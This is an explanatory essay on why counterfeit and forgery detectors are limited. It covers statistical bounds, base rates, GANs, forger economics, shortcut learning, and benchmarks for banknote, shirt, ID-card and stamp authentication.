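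If 90 percent of fakes produce readings in exactly the same proportions as genuine notes, and the other 10 percent are always recognisable, the best possible accuracy is 55 percent. In symbols, f = 0.9g + 0.1r, where r is the distribution of the recognisable fakes and never overlaps with g. Then g − f = 0.1(g − r), so TV is 0.1, which gives the 55 percent limit. For example, out of 1,000 genuine notes and 1,000 fakes, the machine can catch the 100 recognisable fakes. It can't separate the other 900 from the genuine notes, so its best option is to accept all 1,900. It then classifies 1,100 of the 2,000 notes correctly, or 55 percent.

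Making the machine stricter doesn't help much. As *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains, the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine objects it wrongly flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two groups. To catch half the fakes in this example, the machine would have to flag another 400 of the 900 good fakes at random, and it would then also flag about 44 percent of the genuine notes.

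Better software can't raise the limit either. Any program that works on the reading X, whether it sharpens the image, computes a score or runs a large neural network, sorts the possible readings into groups and treats all readings in a group alike. Within a group, readings that are more common among genuine notes can cancel out readings that are more common among fakes. The difference between a group's totals for genuine notes and fakes is therefore never larger than the sum of the differences for its individual readings, so processing can lower TV but can't increase it. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the machine's coin tosses have the same odds for both kinds of note. More training can bring a poor classifier closer to the limit, which is often very useful, but can't take it past the limit.

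The limit on telling genuine notes from counterfeits by appearance depends on what is measured, so a new sensor can change it. An infrared camera may separate notes that look identical in ordinary light, which increases the total variation distance between the measurements of genuine and counterfeit notes. Anyone who says that two notes are indistinguishable should therefore name the equipment used.

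### What provenance adds

Under the working formula, an object's validity (Y) depends only on its history (H). No genuine object has exactly the same history as a fake, so the total variation distance between the joint distributions of appearance (X) and history for genuine and fake objects is 1. A machine that could observe H would therefore make no errors, however good the forger was. The unauthorized Portuguese banknotes of 1925 had completely different histories from the genuine notes, but the total variation distance between the two groups on appearance alone was near zero.

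Even partial access to the notes' histories helps. In the example with 55 percent accuracy, suppose the machine had the true history of a random half of the notes and classified the rest by appearance. It would get all of the first half right and 55 percent of the rest, or 77.5 percent overall, which no improvement to the image classifier could achieve.

In practice a machine reads a record of an object's history, and the record may be wrong. Schnell makes this point about digitally signed records of how a text was written. A valid signature gives the checker evidence that the text alone doesn't contain, but it doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. If forgers can copy or falsify the record, genuine and fake records overlap too, and the same formula applies to them.

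Examining many objects from one source can also help. Reliable detection generally takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples, a result that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* credits to Chakraborty and colleagues. For a TV of 0.1, that would be about a hundred. In the example here, a bank that received 44 notes from one forger would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one crude one, because 0.9⁴⁴ is just under 0.01. But the bank would need to know that the notes came from the same source, which is itself information about their provenance.

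When TV is exactly zero, no number of independent samples is enough to tell valid items from invalid ones. The Lisbon cashier could learn something by comparing two notes only because they shared a serial number and so were not independent.

### When fakes are rare

Because genuine notes vastly outnumber fakes, most of the notes a machine flags can be genuine even if it rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 1 note in 50,000 is fake, and that a machine catches 99 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of genuine notes. In a batch of 5 million notes, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 5,000 genuine notes, so only about 2 percent of the flagged notes would be fake.

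Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any base rate b, catch rate c and false rejection rate r:

> share of flagged notes that are fake = bc / (bc + (1 − b)r)

Accuracy is a poor measure of this machine, which classifies about 99.9 percent of notes correctly, because a machine that accepted everything would be correct about 99.998 percent of the time. For at least half of the first machine's alarms to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 genuine note in 50,000.

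Real base rates are close to this example. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports 14 counterfeits detected per million genuine notes in circulation, or about 1 in 71,000. In the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, the figure for 2025 is under 0.0041 percent, or at most about 41 per million. Canada had a much worse problem in 2004, when detections peaked at almost 500 per million, according to Fung and Shao (2011), in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*. Applying the same hypothetical machine to each gives very different results:

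| Notes | Fakes per million | Share of flagged notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20 | 1.9% |
| Euro, 2025 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Bank of England, 2025 | 41 | 3.9% |
| Canada, 2004 | 500 | 33% |

These comparisons are rough because central banks divide the number of fakes detected in a year by the number of notes in circulation, which isn't quite the chance that the next note in a till is fake. The count leaves out undetected fakes, but the Bank of England says that counterfeits often leave circulation after a single use, so fewer are around on any given day than the yearly total suggests.

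The base rate of counterfeits also changes over time. Dabo (2026), in *UK counterfeit banknotes hit highest level in years*, reports that the number of fakes removed from circulation in Britain rose from about 99,000 in 2024 to about 200,000 in 2025. If nothing else changed, an alarm from the same machine would have become almost twice as likely to be correct.

Whether a 2 percent hit rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A vending machine that hands back a genuine note wastes a few seconds of the customer's time. A shop that called the police at every alarm would accuse about fifty people with genuine notes for each one carrying a fake, and most of those carrying fakes would probably be innocent too.

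A second test can fix much of this. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also reject 98 of the 99 fakes but only about 5 of the 5,000 genuine notes, so about 95 percent of the notes failing both tests would be fake. But independence is hard to achieve. If the first machine rejected a genuine note because its hologram was worn, another machine that checks holograms will probably do the same, so a second test is most useful when it checks different evidence.

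### A forger who learns from the detector

So far we have treated TV as fixed, but forgers try to reduce it. The mathematics of a contest between a forger and a detector comes from a method for generating images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial images, and the discriminator sees both real images and generated ones and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

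The discriminator tries to maximise the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(x)) over artificial ones, where D(x) is its estimate for image x. The generator tries to make the same total as small as possible. Let g(x) now be the probability of a real image x and f(x) the probability that the generator produces it. For each image, the discriminator has to choose D to maximise

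> g(x) log D + f(x) log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives g(x)/D = f(x)/(1 − D), and therefore

> D(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + f(x))

The ideal discriminator outputs ¾ for an image that is three times as likely to be real as artificial. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

That point is also the generator's optimum. Putting the ideal D back into the total gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are the same, so the generator does best only when its output matches the distribution of real images exactly. TV is then zero and the discriminator's accuracy is 50 percent, even though all its training labels were correct.

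The discriminator's ½ reflects the equal numbers of real and artificial images in training. In a country where 1 note in 50,000 is fake, an ideal detector facing perfect forgeries would give every note a 99.998 percent chance of being genuine. That probability is much higher than ½, but the detector would be no better than the discriminator at telling real notes from fake ones.

Training improves the generator by calculating how each small change to its output would alter the discriminator's score, rather than by copying real images directly. A forger with a note-checking machine at home could do something similar by trial and error, so a detector that reveals detailed scores may help forgers improve their fakes.

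The proof assumes that both networks can represent any function. Real networks can't, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge. They also describe a failure in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same image, so its output has too little variety. A forger who prints thousands of excellent notes with one serial number has the same problem.

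### Why most forgers stop early

A generator pays nothing for a better image except computing time, but a forger has to buy paper, ink and presses. In Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, forgers choose how good to make their notes. A forger's expected profit is

> share of notes that pass × number printed × face value − cost of quality − expected legal penalty

Better fakes pass more often but cost more, so a forger stops improving them when the extra revenue no longer covers the extra cost. Suppose a forger prints 10,000 fake fifty-euro notes, and a better hologram would raise the share that pass from 60 to 65 percent. Another 500 notes would pass, worth 25,000 euros, so the hologram is worth buying only if it costs less than that. With five-euro notes, the same improvement would bring in 2,500 euros.

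The American data fit this pattern. Quercioli and Smith cite an earlier finding that 73.6 percent of the fake 100-dollar bills that reached the public were of high quality, compared with 19.2 percent of fake fifties and less than 3 percent of the other denominations. By 2004, forgers were making 98 percent of fake five-dollar bills with cheap digital equipment but only 55 percent of fake hundreds. Quercioli and Smith attribute the "Supernote", a fake 100-dollar bill that they say banks can't detect, to North Korea. It was an exception to forgers' usual thrift, perhaps because a government with its own presses doesn't mind the cost.

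Issuers can also raise TV again by changing the genuine notes. When Canada introduced colourful notes in the 1970s, the rate at which fakes turned up in circulation fell by 93 to 99 percent, depending on the denomination. The effect was temporary, but it shows how much an easily visible feature can help when people don't look closely.

A fairly strong reply to the argument from perfect forgeries is that most actual fakes are cheaply made and imperfect, so appearance remains useful evidence. The ECB says most counterfeits have no security features or only very poor imitations of them. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports a slight rise in the share of simple fakes in Germany in the first half of 2026, including notes marked "movie money", "prop copy" or "facsimile". For fakes like these, TV is close to 1, and a machine that rejected every note without security features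 would do very well.

The reply has two limits. Central banks can describe only the fakes that somebody caught, so their figures can't rule out a small number of excellent ones. The reply also depends on good copies being expensive, which isn't true of every object. Fung and Shao assume in their model that a forger's cost depends on the quality of the fakes and not on how many the forger makes. This fits digital files fairly well, because once someone has made a convincing PDF invoice, the next thousand copies cost almost nothing. Nobody has to copy a revoked licence or a cancelled banknote, because the object was originally genuine.

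### Why more examples don't settle the concept

Even if appearance separated every fake from every genuine note today, a classifier trained on those notes could still learn the wrong thing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008) about Bill Hibbard's proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then build more intelligent machines that valued what the first ones recognised. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do and wouldn't mistake smiley faces for human expressions.

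Yudkowsky thinks this misses the problem. The machine could easily tell a smiley face from a human face, but training examples that contain no molecular smiley faces can't determine whether it would count both as smiles. He supports this by counting concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each concept sorts all these images into positive and negative, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of those remaining, so singling out one concept by examples alone would require a label for every possible image.

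Every real learner can manage with far fewer examples because it favours some concepts over others, which is called inductive bias. Its choice among the concepts that fit the examples depends on this bias, which may not match what its makers had in mind. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about a network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified 100 new photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks only on cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise cloudy weather instead. Yudkowsky never found an original source and says the story may not be true.

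*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes researchers who deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which all the wolves were in snow. The classifier called any animal in snow a wolf, and testing it on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the mistake. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a similar problem in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where models with equally good test scores behaved very differently once in use.

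A network's learning bias often favours the wrong concept. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses networks that can fit their labels using either the intended feature or a shortcut. When the shortcut is common in the training data and gives a stronger signal, the network learns it faster and tends not to use the intended feature early in training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified problem. A banknote's printed design is an extremely strong signal, but an image of the note doesn't show whether a central bank issued it.

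Software for detecting AI-written essays can rely on a shortcut. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors examined 91 English essays by non-native speakers and, on average, wrongly labelled 61.3 percent as AI-generated. This was partly because the detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so help from an AI made the essays look more human. Another team later built detectors for one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results with no bias against non-native speakers, but only for that kind of essay.

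A larger training set helps if it contains objects on which the competing concepts disagree. If two concepts disagree on one note in a million, a random sample of 100,000 notes has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of those notes.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for smiles than for money. He thinks the boundary of "smile" depends on complicated human values that nobody has fully written down, whereas a central bank can usually say which notes it considers valid. Designers can use the bank's answers to choose training examples that exclude wrong rules. For example, India withdrew the 500-rupee note as legal tender at midnight one night in November 2016. Two scans of one such note, taken at 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. that night and given with their times and correct labels, would exclude the rule "matches the design", which a million scans from October could not. A rule that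 rejected every note after midnight would still fit both scans, so the training set would also need a 100-rupee note scanned after midnight, because those notes remained legal tender.

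## How well trained counterfeit detectors perform

Few developers have training examples as carefully chosen as those rupee scans. Most use whatever fakes they can buy, borrow from the police or make themselves, then measure how well a classifier separates the fakes from objects they treat as genuine. The best classifiers get about 99 percent right on banknotes and polo shirts, but some classifiers do no better than chance on identity cards unlike the ones they trained on.

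### From photograph to decision

Most detectors follow the same steps. A phone, scanner or vending machine captures an image, and software finds the object, removes the background and straightens the object. A neural network reduces the pixels to features, which are numbers that might reflect the texture of the printing or the sharpness of a portrait's edge. It then combines the features into a score, and the system accepts the object if the score is above a threshold.

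*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (2025) describes a typical example from a contest organised by Tapia, Nieto and colleagues. One winning team trained a program to outline the card in a photograph, fitted a four-cornered shape to the outline and stretched the contents into a square 336 pixels wide. A large network already trained on other images extracted features from the square, and a small added layer turned them into a score. A score of 1 meant complete confidence that the card was bona fide, the field's term for a card that counts as genuine in the test. If a detector failed to process an image, the organisers recorded a 0, as if it had called the card a fake.

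A higher threshold lowers false acceptance but raises false rejection, so the right choice depends on what each error costs. Let q be the probability that the object is fake, A the cost of accepting a fake and R the cost of rejecting a genuine object. Accepting the object costs qA on average and rejecting it costs (1 − q)R, so rejection is cheaper when

> q > R / (A + R)

If losing a genuine customer costs a bank 50 euros and letting in a fraudster costs 4,950, the bank should reject any card with more than a 1 percent chance of being fake. But a detector's score may not be an accurate probability. A network trained on equal numbers of genuine and fake cards will usually overstate the risk where fakes are rare, so the bank has to adjust the scores for the actual share of fakes before applying the 1 percent threshold.

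Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts the same share of fakes as it rejects of genuine documents. It is useful for comparing detectors, but few operators would choose that threshold. Tapia and colleagues therefore also measured the share of genuine cards each detector rejects when it accepts only 1 percent of fakes. Microblink's *The FREUID Challenge 2026* (2026) sets out the rules of a later contest, in which the organisers measured the share of fakes a detector accepts when it rejects 1 percent of genuine documents. A bank would want Tapia and colleagues' measure if it mainly fears fraud, or the contest's if it mainly fears losing customers.

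### Banknotes and polo shirts

Near-perfect scores on banknotes are common. In a 2021 experiment on Indian notes, a simple method reached 99.9 percent accuracy by giving each note the label of the most similar notes in the training set (cited in Ovi, Hossain and Biswas, 2025, *Quantitative Currency Evaluation in Low-Resource Settings through Pattern Analysis*).

Detectors have also scored well on realistic fakes. In their own experiment, Ovi and colleagues tested five networks on a public collection of Bangladeshi 500 and 1,000 taka notes that includes counterfeits obtained with the help of law enforcement agencies. The networks had accuracies of 93 to 99 percent and caught 90 to 98 percent of the fakes, and a network of only 1.1 megabytes did as well as any.

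However, the collection contains six photographs of each note. Ovi and colleagues put 80 percent of the images in the training set, and they don't report keeping each note's photographs together. If they divided the photographs at random, 99.97 percent of the test photographs would have had at least one other photograph of the same note in the training set. A network could then do well partly by matching the creases and stains of individual notes. Seized counterfeits may also come from a few print runs, and somebody had already identified all of them as fakes.

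Even if the scores are accurate, a detector that caught 98 percent of fakes and rejected 1 percent of genuine notes would flag about 730 genuine notes for every fake it caught, at the euro's rate of 14 fakes per million notes.

Polo shirts also have an issuer of sorts, since a shirt is a genuine Lacoste only if Lacoste authorised it. *Deep neural network-based detection of counterfeit products from smartphone images* (Garcia-Cotte, Mellouli and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained to judge shirts from photographs of the crocodile emblem. Most of the team work for Cypheme, the company behind the system. Lacoste supplied genuine shirts, ordinary fakes and careful copies known as "super fakes", which the team photographed with various phones in varied lighting. They also used pictures that customs officers had sent to Lacoste for an opinion. For the final test, workers at a Lacoste plant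 in Troyes, France, used the system on shirts that online customers had returned.

The best of nine networks declined to judge 3.06 percent of the 1,702 test images as ambiguous and was 99.71 percent accurate on the rest, so it skipped about 52 images and got about five wrong. Another network judged every image and was 98.95 percent accurate. But Garcia-Cotte and colleagues don't report how many test images showed fakes, or how many errors were fakes accepted as genuine. If nearly all the shirts were genuine, a program that accepted everything would also have scored well, and five missed fakes could have been a large share of the fakes.

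Lacoste's own experts decided which shirts were fake. Garcia-Cotte and colleagues acknowledge that super fakes sometimes fool experts, and they expect their system to be more accurate than the experts. This test can't show that, because whenever a fake fooled the experts, its label was wrong, and a network that correctly identified it would have been scored as wrong. Examining the emblem also couldn't reveal a misissue, such as a shirt that a licensed factory sewed beyond its order with the correct thread and machines.

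### Handwritten signatures

Nobody signs exactly the same way twice, so software compares a questioned signature with several reference signatures from the same person and accepts it if the differences are small enough. A scan shows only the shape and darkness of the strokes. A tablet also records their order, speed and sometimes pressure, which are harder to copy from a signature on paper.

Researchers distinguish between two kinds of signature forgery. A random forgery is another person's ordinary signature, made without any attempt at imitation. To make a skilled forgery, someone studies the victim's signature and practises it. Random forgeries are much easier to detect because most people's signatures look nothing alike, so an error rate means little unless the mix of forgeries in the test is known. If a system accepts 1 percent of random forgeries and 15 percent of skilled ones, its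 false acceptance rate will be 1 percent in a test with only random forgeries and 8 percent in a test with equal numbers of each.

The mix of skilled and unskilled forgeries that a bank receives depends on who steals the cheques. A stranger who finds a chequebook may never have seen the owner's signature, but a relative or bookkeeper has probably seen it hundreds of times. The skilled forgeries in research collections usually come from volunteers, who have less reason to practise than thieves.

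Comparing signatures also doesn't establish whether one is valid. An autopen signature would match the president's whether or not he had decided to sign. Someone who signs with their left hand because their right hand is broken would probably fail the comparison, but the signature would still bind them.

### Identity cards

Many banks now open accounts for customers who send a photograph of an identity card, and a fraudster can exploit this in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster photographs a fake, such as a printed copy, a card displayed on a screen or a card with another face glued on. In an injection attack, the fraudster sends an altered image file directly into the system, so there may be no physical fake. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of the field, describes OnlyFake, an underground platform that sold realistic fake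 passports and driving licences for about 15 dollars each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents.

The contest that Tapia and colleagues ran tested how well detectors spot presentation attacks, using a hidden set of 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. In one track, teams trained their detectors on 12,000 images of mock cards and attacks on them. The best entry had an equal error rate of about 11 percent, and it rejected 61 percent of genuine cards when set to let through 1 percent of fakes. In the other track, teams could use private collections. The winner, a company called Incode, had 130,000 images of authentic documents. Its equal error rate was about 6 percent, and it rejected 23 percent of genuine cards when set to let through 1 percent of fakes. This was a big improvement on the 2024 contest, where the best equal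 error rate was almost 22 percent, but a bank would still find it unacceptable to turn away nearly a quarter of its honest applicants.

Training on real cards from the wrong countries may not help. The Swiss research institute Idiap entered the same kind of network in both tracks. The network's equal error rate was 14 percent with the mock cards alone, but 32 percent after Idiap added about 48,000 images of real documents, mainly from Switzerland and its neighbours. Only about 6,000 of the added images showed fakes, and this imbalance may also have raised the error rate.

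### FantasyID and later tests

*FantasyID* (Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on digitally altered images of ID cards. Privacy rules and restrictions on tampering with official documents make real cards hard to use, so the researchers invented 13 card designs in ten languages. They filled these with made-up personal details and photographs of real people, printed 362 plastic cards and captured each one with two phones and an office scanner. They then used AI tools to swap faces or rewrite text in the images. They tested four existing detectors without retraining them, setting each threshold so that the detector accepted 10 percent of the forgeries in a validation set.

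On the test set, the detectors accepted 4 to 8 percent of the forgeries but rejected 48 to 93 percent of the unaltered cards. The paper counts unaltered cards as positives, so the "false negative rates close to 50%" in its abstract refer to unaltered cards that were rejected, not forgeries that were accepted.

These totals hide a large difference between kinds of forgery. The detector TruFor looks for breaks in the faint noise pattern that a camera leaves across a photograph. It accepted almost none of the images with rewritten text, which the forging software had pasted in with little blending, but it accepted 35 percent of the face swaps, whose edges the software had blurred into the surroundings. It accepted only 38 percent of the unaltered cards, so it could barely tell them from the face swaps. Another detector, UniFD, accepted 7.3 percent of both the face swaps and the unaltered cards,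 so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. It did little better on rewritten text, because it shrinks each image to 224 pixels on its shortest side, which weakens the traces around small text.

*DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 26 teams could train their detectors on FantasyID. The organisers scored the teams by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The winner scored 0.991 on FantasyID's test cards but 0.719 on a hidden set of 20,000 images of real documents and forgeries made from them. No team did better than chance on forgeries for which the organisers had adapted a text-editing model to the real documents, changed a single field such as a birth date, and blended the edit smoothly into the background.

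One team added simple checks on edges and fonts, as well as software that read the dates on each card and rejected impossible ones. Together these raised the team's overall score only from 0.706 to 0.709, perhaps because most of the forgeries had plausible dates.

Das and colleagues then tested nine publicly available models on cards that none of them had seen. They rebuilt card layouts from public reference images, filled them in with AI editing tools, printed 140 cards on plastic and photographed each with four devices. They compared the resulting 560 images with 136 images of genuine documents. At the default threshold of 0.5, the models accepted 24 to 37 percent of the fakes. At stricter thresholds that let through only 1 percent of fakes, they rejected 73 to 100 percent of the genuine documents.

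The winner of the DeepID challenge had an equal error rate of 51 percent in this test, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to find traces of digital editing, which printing and rephotographing a card can hide. GPT-5, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, had the lowest equal error rate, at 14 percent. Das and colleagues ran the tests in June 2026 on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI and Google already had newer models by then, and current ones may do better. The sample was also small, and four photographs of the same card are not four independent tests.

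Some results are more encouraging. Das and colleagues report that a small model trained on genuine Chilean and Mexican cards had equal error rates of about 1 percent for Chile and 6 percent for Mexico. Another system, trained on American cards, grouped 20,448 Canadian IDs by similarity and found 276 cases of fraud, 222 of which existing detectors had missed. Like the Lisbon cashier with his two banknotes, it could make comparisons that are impossible when checking one card at a time.

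### Traces of the forger's tools

Training teaches a detector to use any clue that separates the fakes in the training set from the genuine items, including clues that later forgeries won't contain. Microblink's *What We Learned from the First FREUID Challenge* points out that card designs, cameras and forging software all keep changing once a detector is in use.

The winning team in DeepID noticed that the genuine training images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the forged ones a quality of 75, so a detector could have scored well just by measuring compression. The team removed this clue by recompressing images at random qualities during training. Malformed letters may be another temporary clue. In 200 attempts at AI text editing on ID cards, Das and colleagues got correctly formed characters in 98 percent of English fields but only 12 percent of Chinese and 6 percent of Bengali ones. A detector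 that looked for malformed Bengali letters would work only until editing tools could form them correctly.

In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to find and weaken such shortcuts in a network that detects fake faces rather than fake documents. They first trained a linear classifier to identify, from the network's features, which method had produced each fake. They then used a standard technique called singular value decomposition to find the few directions in the features that were most useful for this. When they kept only those directions, the detector still did well on familiar kinds of forgery but failed on new ones, which is good evidence that the directions were shortcuts.

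They tried two remedies. One changes how the network trains. If g is the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the features, and the columns of U are the shortcut directions, the method replaces g with

> g − αUUᵀg

Here UUᵀg is the part of g that lies along the shortcuts, and α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much of it to remove. The other remedy, applied after training, finds neurons that both influence the real-or-fake decision and respond strongly to the forging method, then reduces their output.

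Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real image, so guessing scores 0.5. They trained the Xception network on faces that software had animated with another person's movements. It scored 0.998 on similar fakes but only 0.377, worse than guessing, on faces altered with editing tools. Reducing the output of the shortcut neurons raised the lower score to 0.907, recovering about 85 percent of the loss.

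That was the best case. The same remedy raised the score of another network, ResNet, only from 0.403 to 0.406 on the same task, although the change to training raised it to 0.605. When Wang and colleagues trained Xception on face swaps or on completely synthetic faces, the change to training improved its average score by only about 0.01, partly because the average was already around 0.9. Suppressing shortcuts is worth trying, but it can't be relied on to make a detector work against an unfamiliar forger.

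It also needs training images labelled by forging technique, and the probe can find only traces that differ between techniques. Every fake in the DeepID training set has the same JPEG quality, so that setting doesn't help the probe tell techniques apart. The method would therefore probably leave the JPEG-quality shortcut in place.

### What the labels stand for

FantasyID tests whether a detector can find manipulation. A card in the dataset counts as genuine if nobody altered its image after the researchers captured it. No authority issued any of the 362 cards, so under the working formula they are all invalid, and a perfect checker of validity would reject every one.

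Many other collections have the same limitation. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) explains that mock cards are easier to obtain because real ones contain sensitive personal information. Das and colleagues list nine public datasets or families of datasets, only one of which uses real identity documents. It contains small patches of Spanish cards, so it provides no whole cards for training a detector.

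An unissued card printed on plastic can be labelled genuine in one dataset and fake in another. In the training set from Tapia and colleagues, the bona fide images showed mock designs that the organisers had printed on PVC cards. In their test set, a copy printed on PVC counted as an attack, as did the printed cards in the benchmark by Das and colleagues. Detectors trained on the mock cards had the most difficulty with print attacks, perhaps partly because of the conflicting labels.

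It can be reasonable for a detector's "bona fide" label to mean only that an image is unaltered. A bank might use one program to detect altered images and a separate check for official status. The first program would be working correctly if it passed a revoked card, but it would be a mistake to read its "bona fide" as "valid".

| Case | Correct answer in a manipulation test | Official status |
|---|---|---|
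| Current, unaltered card that an agency properly issued | Bona fide | Valid |
| Unaltered FantasyID card | Bona fide | Never issued |
| Card that a corrupt clerk printed on the agency's machine without authority | Bona fide | Void |
| Licence that the agency revoked yesterday | Bona fide | Revoked |
| Photograph of a phone screen showing someone's current card | Screen attack | Valid |

The clerk's card has the right plastic, ink and layout, so a better detector would be more confident that it was genuine. A revoked licence or a withdrawn rupee note looks the same as it did when it was valid. Expiry is easier to catch because the date is usually printed on the card, where software can read it. The last row shows the opposite problem, in which an honest customer may photograph an image of their card on a screen because the card itself is at home.

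A developer could label misissued and revoked cards as fakes and retrain the detector. But the accuracy bound would still apply, so the detector could learn almost nothing useful from the images and might pick up a pattern in the portraits instead. If an agency revoked more licences from young men, the detector could learn to reject young men's valid licences.

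## Checking origin and official records

A revoked licence looks exactly like a valid one, so a checker has to find out what has happened to it since it was issued. Each condition in the working formula for validity (issue, authority and no later revocation or expiry) can be tested, but the tools all test facts about somebody's equipment, records, keys or powers instead of facts about the object.

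### Marks that are hard to copy

Watermarks and holograms are difficult to reproduce, but the issuer makes them by the million, so a forger with the right equipment can too. Other marks arise by chance, and even the issuer can't duplicate them. Ordinary paper has such a mark because its fibres settle at random, so each sheet scatters light in its own pattern. *Identity Document and banknote security forensics* (2019), a survey, describes how a scanner can turn this pattern into a string of bits, or "paper fingerprint". The fingerprint stays the same after the sheet is crumpled, scribbled on or soaked in water. If the central bank had scanned the washed note before issuing it, a second scan could have shown that it was the same piece of paper.

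A forger's sheet of paper also has a unique fingerprint, so a fingerprint can show that a document is official only if the issuer has recorded it. The checker therefore depends on the issuer's list of fingerprints.

Companies that can't scan every sheet often print a copy-detection pattern, a small square of random black and white dots, and keep the digital template. Printing blurs the dots slightly. A forger who scans the pattern and reprints it blurs them again, and a checker can detect the extra damage by comparing the print with the template. But a forger can use a neural network to work out the original dots and print from a clean file. *Machine learning attack on copy detection patterns* (2021) found that a network recovered the dots more accurately than two simpler methods at every dot density. A single good scan could be enough, according to *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns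 via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* (2026).

In *Diffusion-Based Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns*, Atoki, Tkachenko and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise which press had printed a pattern. They used 4,320 prints. A third were genuine prints from two industrial presses, the 5500 and the 7600. The rest were copies, made by estimating the dots in a genuine print and printing them on one of the same two presses. To test a print, the system adds random noise to the stored template, and the network tries to predict that noise using the print and a description of how it might have been made. The system repeats this for each of six descriptions, such as "printed on the 5500, then reprinted on the 7600", and chooses the one that gives the most accurate predictions over 50 trials. It accepts the print only if that description names the press that should have made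 it.

The system rejected about 12 of 288 genuine prints (4.2 percent) and accepted about 3 of 576 copies (0.5 percent), for an average error of 2.3 percent. Measuring only how closely a print resembled its template gave an average error of about 28 percent. In another test, Atoki and colleagues left two kinds of copy out of the training, and the system still rejected every copy of both kinds.

These are good results for a hard problem, but they come from two presses and one scanner. The method also assumes that the checker knows every press a forger might use. The false rejection rate is too high for screening objects that are nearly all genuine, so the system would be more useful for checking packages that customs officers already suspect.

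*Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing* recommends photographing prints as they leave the press and using the photographs as a second reference. This improved accuracy on both cheap and expensive phones. Atoki and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a reference image of every print because the databases would be so large.

Even a perfect version of either method would only establish which press made an object. Waterlow printed Reis's banknotes using the Bank of Portugal's own plates, so they would have passed either check.

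### Britain's barcoded stamps

Serial numbers are easy to copy, so checking one is only as reliable as the register used. The register can show whether the issuer ever issued a number and whether anyone has used or cancelled the object since. It can also reveal duplicates, like those the Lisbon cashier found by chance in 1925.

Royal Mail, the British postal company, began printing a unique barcode on its regular stamps in February 2022. Royal Mail's *Know where your old stamps are?* gives 31 January 2023 as the deadline for using regular stamps without one, followed by six months in which the company still delivered such letters without a surcharge. Pictorial special stamps and old Christmas stamps stayed valid, so in August 2023 an old Christmas stamp still covered postage but an equally old regular stamp showing the Queen's profile did not. As with India's rupee notes, the issuer still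 had an obligation to holders, who can swap the old stamps for barcoded ones with no deadline.

Sorting machines read the barcodes and divert any letter whose stamp looks suspicious. An employee then examines the stamp with special equipment and decides whether it is counterfeit. According to Linn's Stamp News, Royal Mail raised the charge for a counterfeit stamp from £2.50 to £5 in October 2023, and the recipient usually had to pay it.

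By early 2024 dozens of people were disputing these findings, and many insisted that their stamps came from a post office. Sheldon (2024), in *Royal Mail machines ‘can mistake genuine stamps for counterfeits’*, reports that Catherine Prest complained through her member of parliament, after which Royal Mail rechecked her stamp, admitted that it was genuine and offered her a £5 cheque. An unnamed Royal Mail executive said that the machines could be "overly sensitive" but that a human expert always made the final decision and very rarely got it wrong. An expert presumably also misjudged Prest's stamp.

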